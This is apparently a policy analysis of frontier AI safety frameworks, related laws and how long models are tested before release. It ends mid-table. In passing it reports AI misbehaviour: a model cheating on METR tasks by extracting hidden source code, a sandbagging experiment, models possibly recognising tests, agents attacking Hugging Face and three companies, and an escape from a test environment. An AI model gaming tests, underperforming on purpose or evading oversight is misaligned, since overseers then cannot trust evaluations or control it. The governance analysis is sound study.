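Developers themselves wrote most of the rules on testing before release. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar documents, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

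The protection these rules give depends on what a developer has to know about a model before people use it, who judges whether that knowledge is enough, and what happens if it isn't. Anthropic's policy is worth following in detail because it has gone through nine versions in under three years and the company has explained most of the changes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

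As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If those safeguards weren't ready when a model needed them, the company would pause. From October 2024, it also had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the policy's capability thresholds, so uncertainty about a model's abilities counted against it.

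The October 2024 revision also loosened the testing rules. Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also dropped two numerical rules, one on how much computing power to use for capability elicitation and one requiring a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company said the science of testing wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer.

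Anthropic had broken some of the old rules by then, and its page of policy updates lists the first year's shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models meaningfully less safe. The missing elicitation is more worrying than the delay, because repeated attempts alone can raise a model's score by more than ten points.

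In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, after building new filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That may well be right, but the company changed the standard in the same month it had to meet it, and it didn't need any outsider's agreement.

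The promise to pause also had an exception. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

### What version 3 requires

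In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its earlier promise. The new version, 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the stricter measures are recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this structure.

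The main new document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic has to explain how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and can release a model without waiting for the next one. Each report describes the models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months.

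A separate rule partly fills this gap.

| Situation | What Anthropic publishes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | A Risk Report on all public models and the riskier internal ones | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Public release of a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly | An analysis of that model's risks | When it releases the model |
| Internal use of a model that could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of reaching that conclusion |

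The 30 days run from the day Anthropic decides that an internal model is riskier. If it decides this two weeks after staff start using the model, the public may hear about the risk six weeks after that use began. The rule also covers only risks from misaligned models and from automated AI research. Anthropic reviews models before its staff use them, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on that process. But the policy sets no minimum length for the review, so the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview was the company's own choice.

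The thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in sensitive positions, and the automation of research, but not hacking. Anthropic therefore went beyond what those thresholds required when it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. A framework can omit the hazard that matters most in a given year, and in 2026 the company made up for that by using its judgement.

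The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve the report. This is a useful check because every developer can make that argument about its own model.

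Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive after the release decision. They can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

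At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't become significantly more likely. In practice, this argument is a chain of claims, with confidence expressed in words. In its August report, for example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had gone unnoticed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways this could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

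If Anthropic can't make a strong argument, it has to discuss the gap in its Risk Report. It may still release the model in most circumstances.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Two promises to delay survive in an appendix, and both apply only to highly capable models.

One promise applies when Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it is six months ahead and needs eight months to finish its safeguards, the promise lapses before the safeguards are finished.

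The other applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

One careless competitor close behind Anthropic would cancel both promises, because Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. This is probably the normal situation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

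Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. Since April 2026, the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when no rule requires it.

### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers determine how fast AI advances. The developer that paused also can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence the others.

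A pause makes the world more dangerous, though, only if the lost research and influence matter more than keeping one risky model out of use, and the policy doesn't estimate either. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument also works best for a developer that is actually more careful than its rivals, as most developers probably believe they are.

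Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had expected its thresholds to give clear signals that would persuade governments and other developers to act, but found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

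Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which concluded that nobody can currently provide enough security to stop the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

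thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. Both are right about the text, but the objection is about what people reasonably believed, and an exception in a footnote doesn't answer it. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

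### Why a costly threshold may go undeclared

Williams and Freund also discuss a problem that would affect any safety framework. Under the old policy, crossing a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a company expects to lose 200 if it treats a model as safe when the model has in fact crossed a threshold. Responding to the threshold costs C, whether or not the model has really crossed it. If p is the company's estimate of the probability that it has, declaring the threshold crossed pays only when

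p × 200 > C.

The company should declare at a probability of 10% if the response is a set of filters that costs 20, but should wait until it is 80% sure if the response is a pause that costs 160. It may not become that sure for a long time in the zone of ambiguity, so the strictest rule can end up giving the least protection.

One way to reduce a developer's incentive to deny that its model has crossed the threshold is to require less of the developer when that happens. Another is to let an outsider judge whether the model has crossed it, since an outsider doesn't lose money from a pause. Anthropic thinks that third parties with authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations.

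Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and they don't expect a Risk Report describing an unacceptable risk to cause the same reaction. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

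On the other hand, they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they consider the loss smaller than it looks. The company didn't lower any safeguard already in place. Its reports now cover some internal models, which they think no other leading company reports on in such a structured way. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it won't keep.

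That is a reasonable view of the change, but it depends on their low confidence in the old promise. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic would have paused would think much more was lost in February. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could easily have made further commitments, such as requiring board approval for any release above a certain level of ability.

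### A threshold met by forecast

Events later in 2026 showed how hard it is to apply the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has changed its definition several times.

| Version | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, with a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
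| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled or will double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation |

Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Despite its decision, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold and the duty to make a full safety case when a model reached it.

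In version 3.4, "double" speed means two normal years of progress in one year. If a normal year makes AI development 9 times as effective, a year at double speed makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Anthropic compares the pace with both the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much and the progress it would expect without AI's help.

AI could therefore double the speed of progress without crossing Anthropic's threshold. Suppose that progress from people and computing power slows to a factor of 3 a year, and that help from AI brings the total back to 9. Since 3 × 3 = 9, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. But the overall pace hasn't changed, and Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The company would still depend on AI for half of its progress, measured this way, which is a hazard if nobody can properly check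 the AI's work.

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been reached. No existing measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

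On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in papers for its stock-market listing, it declared that the threshold had been met. It based this declaration on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend.

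Using forecasts makes sense here, because a company that waits for proof will react late. Zinner also found that Anthropic had added a sentence to the papers admitting that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, and Anthropic had METR leave some of them out of its public assessment. Anthropic also hasn't explained yet what follows from the declaration, saying only that it is evaluating the implications.

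The declaration fits the idea that companies are more willing to say they have crossed a threshold when the consequences are milder, since crossing this one no longer leads to a pause in most circumstances. But it is a single case, and a company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks to investors.

Twenty days later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely, but rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. Lotz reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the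 company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The appendix on competitors didn't clearly require this delay, and the delay weakens the argument that one company can't afford to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, but one morning's share price proves little about the long-run cost, and six weeks is much shorter than the pause that the higher safety levels might have required.

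### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was revising, sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

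OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. In Astra's case, OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the Critical threshold as a reason for caution.

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

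These conditions are stricter than the old exception in Anthropic's policy, which could apply before a rival had released anything. They still allow a large drop in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 90 out of 100 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that rate 50, OpenAI could lower its own to 51 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but once the rival's model is available to everyone, OpenAI can more easily argue that its own model adds little risk.

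Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. Its September 2025 version lists "critical capability levels" for misuse, for automated AI research and for models that might undermine human control. The company runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company prepares a case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body must approve that case before release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the same steps apply before large-scale internal use.

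Google DeepMind made a version of the collective-action argument a year before Anthropic did. Since February 2025, its framework has treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them. All three companies therefore make some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do.

### How twelve frameworks scored

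*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 review mentioned earlier, compared the policies of twelve companies with standard practice in industries where accidents can kill people. It used 65 criteria in four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for this work.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a lot by adopting one another's practices. The other 48 points were for things that no company was doing fully.

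Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, specified the level of model ability at which they would stop development, or searched systematically for risks that nobody had thought of. Yet many of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had signed a commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

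The review graded documents, and a company can write a thorough policy and ignore it. A company can also take precautions that aren't in its policy, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The percentages depend on which criteria the reviewers chose, and a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company has dealt with 35% of its risk. Several companies, including Anthropic, have changed their frameworks since the review. The low scores are still good evidence that these policies leave much to the judgement of the people applying them.

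### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest of these rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who violate these duties up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

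A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign it decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of their tests. They go ahead with a model only if its risks fall within that level. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the release date. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter report first and the full version up to 15 business days later.

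The developer therefore decides whether to release the model and does not need an official's approval. But the Commission can demand information, test the model itself, and require the developer to restrict it or take it off the market. The Commission has some of the power that Anthropic's policy keeps inside the company, although it may use that power only after people have begun to use the model.

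California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. A developer with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of any part outsiders played in it. It must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days.

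The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so it can be more ambitious in its Responsible Scaling Policy. However, breaking a promise that appears only in that policy may not break the law.

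The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. When it takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

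| Rule | What the developer does by release | Who decides | If the developer can't show that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Tests the model, reduces systemic risks, sends a report | Developer, but the Commission can intervene | Signatories of the code must not go ahead |
| California's SB 53 | Publishes a framework and a summary of its risk assessment | Developer | It must disclose its assessment but may release the model, unless its own framework forbids this |
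| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Developer | Much the same as in California |

### Voluntary rules in Washington

No US federal law requires developers to test AI models for hazards before release. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government early access to a new model for up to 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not give the government power to license models. US and UK government testers otherwise depend on agreements with the companies, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US testing body in August 2024.

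The government has had more influence in practice than the order suggests, as the suspension of Fable 5 and the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 showed. A developer under this kind of pressure can't know in advance what evidence will satisfy officials. A licensing law would be more burdensome, but it would have to set out the tests and allow an appeal.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to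 press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Voluntary rules can still change what companies do. Amodei credits the accord with encouraging companies to use embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. But the accord doesn't solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise, because a company that signs it still can't be sure a rival will bear the same costs.

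Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei partly did so in his November essay, which proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast developers can use AI to build more capable AI. Nolan reports that the assessments would cover training runs inside the company, so a developer would have to examine some hazards well before release. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

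## How long testing lasts and what shortens it

Few of these policies and laws set a minimum length for testing. The European code of practice comes closest, with guidance that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. Developers have usually given outside testers less time than that.

### Known testing periods

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, contains the fullest list of testing times. The figures come from testers' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked the results.

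Two press reports about OpenAI give details missing from the official documents. A Washington Post story from July 2024, carried by the Sun Journal, describes the tests of GPT-4o. A Financial Times story from April 2025, summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, reports six months of testing for GPT-4 but only days for later models. The Financial Times story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

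| Model and release date | Time | What happened in that time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 6 months | Testing before release | Press report; OpenAI's system card says it began recruiting outside testers in August 2022 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1 week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks | Unnamed sources, including an OpenAI representative |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About 10 weeks | Red-teaming before release | Inferred from the developer's dates |
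| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days | METR's tests | Tester |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 12 days | METR's tests | Tester |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | METR's access to an earlier version | Developer |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About 1 week | Most of METR's work | Tester |
| OpenAI's latest models, early 2025 | "Just days" | Tests by staff and outside groups | Unnamed sources |
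| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days, or 3 weeks | METR's tests | Developer, then tester |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks | METR's tests | Tester |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | At most 7 days | UK AISI's access before release | Developer |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 weeks | METR's tests | Tester |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days | UK AISI's tests | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days | UK AISI's tests | Developer |
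| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 24 hours | Anthropic's checks before internal use | Developer |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days | Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Developer |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 13 days | Restricted preview | Developer |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 27 days | From first warning to release | Developer |

Few of these figures cover a full testing period. Most cover only the time one outside group had, so comparing GPT-4's six months with Opus 4.6's three working days exaggerates the decline. Testing times can differ widely even for a single model. Red-teamers worked on early versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks, but OpenAI fit its tests for catastrophic risks into one week.

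Following one tester over time gives a fairer comparison. METR had 6 days with o1-preview in 2024, about a week with each of two models in February 2025, and two or three weeks with each of three later releases. Its testing time grew in the same year that the Financial Times reported cuts. (The two figures for o3 may also agree, since 15 working days are three weeks.) UK AISI's time fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but two models are too few to show a trend.

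GPT-5 comes closest to the European guidance. METR received the first version 20 working days before release and shared preliminary results after about three weeks. miclchen warns that developers often disclose no duration, so the models in the table may not be typical. A tester who gets access seven days before a launch may also have fewer than seven days to test.

### What the calendar leaves out

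OpenAI told the Financial Times that calendar time is a poor measure of testing. The Decoder reports that the company pointed to automated tests, which run faster. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints it tests, versions saved before development ends, are nearly identical to the models it releases. A former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice.

The point about automation is partly right. Suppose that testing a model once took 60 working days, 40 for running tests and 20 for designing new ones and reading the results. If automation makes running the tests 20 times as fast, that part takes 2 days, and the company can cut the total to 22 days without dropping any of the work. But if it cuts the total to 5 days, people have only 3 days to design tests and read results, which used to take them 20.

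AI models can do some of the reading too, but not yet reliably. In September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said the AI tools investigators used on the records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were "super, super unreliable" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

Companies can also argue that a new model is much like the last one, which they have already tested. This argument is weaker when progress is fast. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four months, a model released two months after its predecessor can do tasks 1.4 times as long, and one released six months after can do tasks 2.8 times as long.

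Outside testers say they lacked time mostly for slow human work, such as developing new experiments. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Running more copies of existing tests wouldn't have helped, because Apollo needed new ones.

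Some hazards also take a long time to find. Windows Central, citing the Financial Times, reports that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Testers with better tools might find them sooner today, but nobody has published a comparison. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had reportedly run its most demanding tests, which involve fine-tuning a model on specially collected data, only on older, less capable models. That is a serious omission because fine-tuning brought out the hidden abilities in the sandbagging experiment.

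Newer models can lengthen the part of testing that people do. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating, so someone had to decide how to count it.

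OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning. Testers can probably learn more in a week with this access than in a week with the public product.

### Launch dates, rivals and investors

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a launch date setting the length of a test. According to the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders chose a date in May 2024, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. An anonymous representative of the testing team confirmed that the tests took one week. The representative thought this was enough time to finish them but called the timing "squeezed".

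The team had prepared for this by holding practice runs and arranging for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This fallback was sensible because a bad result would no longer have meant cancelling the launch, but it didn't give the testers more time to find one.

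OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days.

It is less certain why the date mattered so much. City AM attributes the haste to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and Windows Central reports a tester's view that higher demand makes the company want to release its models faster. These explanations are plausible, but they come from outsiders and unnamed insiders and don't show that a particular rival's launch shortened a particular test. To check the prediction from the race models, a researcher would need to know when each company expected its rivals to release, and companies keep that secret.

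Some people with direct knowledge have spoken on the record. William Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team there, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both had left or were leaving after disagreements.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, amid talk of a $30 trillion market.

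Anthropic's share sale could either shorten or lengthen testing. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) dates the listing to 19 November. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the shares dipped below their $83 offer price the following week. A drop like that might lead a company to hurry its next product, but Anthropic announced a delay, and the price rose to $98.85 in early trading. Sceptics had already suggested that such announcements are partly a sales technique. Scientific American noted that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic filed for the sale, and soon after a funding round that valued the company at close to $1 trillion.

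Employees may also fear delay, because it holds up their projects and may lower the value of their shares. The public evidence mostly shows employees asking for more testing time, but it may be misleading, since employees who want a faster launch have little reason to talk to journalists.

### Real work before the tests are finished

Companies also want to keep tests short because their own researchers want to use the model. Amodei writes in his November essay that AI companies have for years used models for everyday work such as writing code to filter training data and making chips run more efficiently. A better model helps researchers build the next one faster, so every week of testing before internal use also delays the company's research.

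Testing a model just before public release doesn't protect anyone while the model is still internal. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that merely storing a powerful model's weights creates a risk of theft. It called for earlier testing and for forecasts of a model's abilities before training begins.

According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. The public got a version of its successor on 9 June, 105 days after internal use began. Anthropic's check before internal use took 24 hours, about 1% of the time it then spent on precautions before public use. The two periods needn't be equal, because most of the later caution concerned criminals, who weren't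 a threat inside the company, but a model that acts recklessly is a hazard in internal use too.

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used a chart from METR's October assessment of Anthropic to measure the gap between the company's best internal and public models. From late February to late September, the best internal model led by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. The average rises to 5.4 when Brinton counts the weeks in which Fable was withdrawn, because the company still had the model while the public did not.

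Outside researchers complained about this in 2026. Chan said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish hadn't represented the settings in which they used the models. He linked missing safeguards to some of the year's incidents without naming one. The companies have admitted part of this. OpenAI had switched off its misuse filters in the test that reached Hugging Face, and Gioino notes that Anthropic acknowledged its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they attacked three companies.

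There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI followed its own rules. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts questioned whether the company had properly put in place its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. Experts had made a similar complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and OpenAI replied that its framework didn't require the safeguards in that case. If so, the framework allowed the company to use a model with High hacking ability internally without them. OpenAI has since given internal deployment its own section in Astra's system card.

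### What slowing down has cost

Companies sometimes slow down. Gioino reports that OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months, after another escape from a test environment. GPT-5.6 and Astra each reached the public less than a month after OpenAI first announced limits on them.

Anthropic's delay in November was longer. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work. At the time, Nolan was reporting growing criticism of Anthropic from people in AI safety who had once been its closest allies, so outside pressure can lengthen a schedule as well as shorten it.

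The delay may matter less for safety than for Anthropic's finances. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continued while the training run was on hold. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The time is still useful if Anthropic uses it for the planned security and alignment work.

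### A minimum wait before internal use

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) proposes a fixed delay. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies a model's exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The delay would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since problems with long tasks, memory and groups of agents take longer to appear.

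The rule would cover models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early. The rule would let developers keep training during the wait, partly because banning this would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

If a model can be used as soon as it passes its tests, a developer gains a day of use for each day it cuts from testing. A fixed wait removes that incentive, because finishing early doesn't let the developer use the model any sooner. The rule can't ensure that the tests are good, though, and a developer could file the hash and do very little for ten days.

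annawang's rule could also delay some discoveries, because it would forbid using a model for ordinary work during the wait, which is how Anthropic's staff found the worst behaviours of Mythos Preview. Amodei avoids this problem by suggesting a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Employees could still use it for other things and report what went wrong. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says may grow longer.

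The main objection is that a wait slows progress much less than its length suggests, because research carries on with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster, but they have to wait 60 days for it. During the wait they do 60 days' worth of work, measured at the old pace, instead of 72, and they need 10 days with the new model to make up the difference. If the model would double their speed, the same wait sets them back 30 days. A wait therefore slows a company more when AI does more of the research, as Amodei wants it to.

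| Length of wait | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock | Delay to full automation of AI research, according to Lifland |
|---|---|---|
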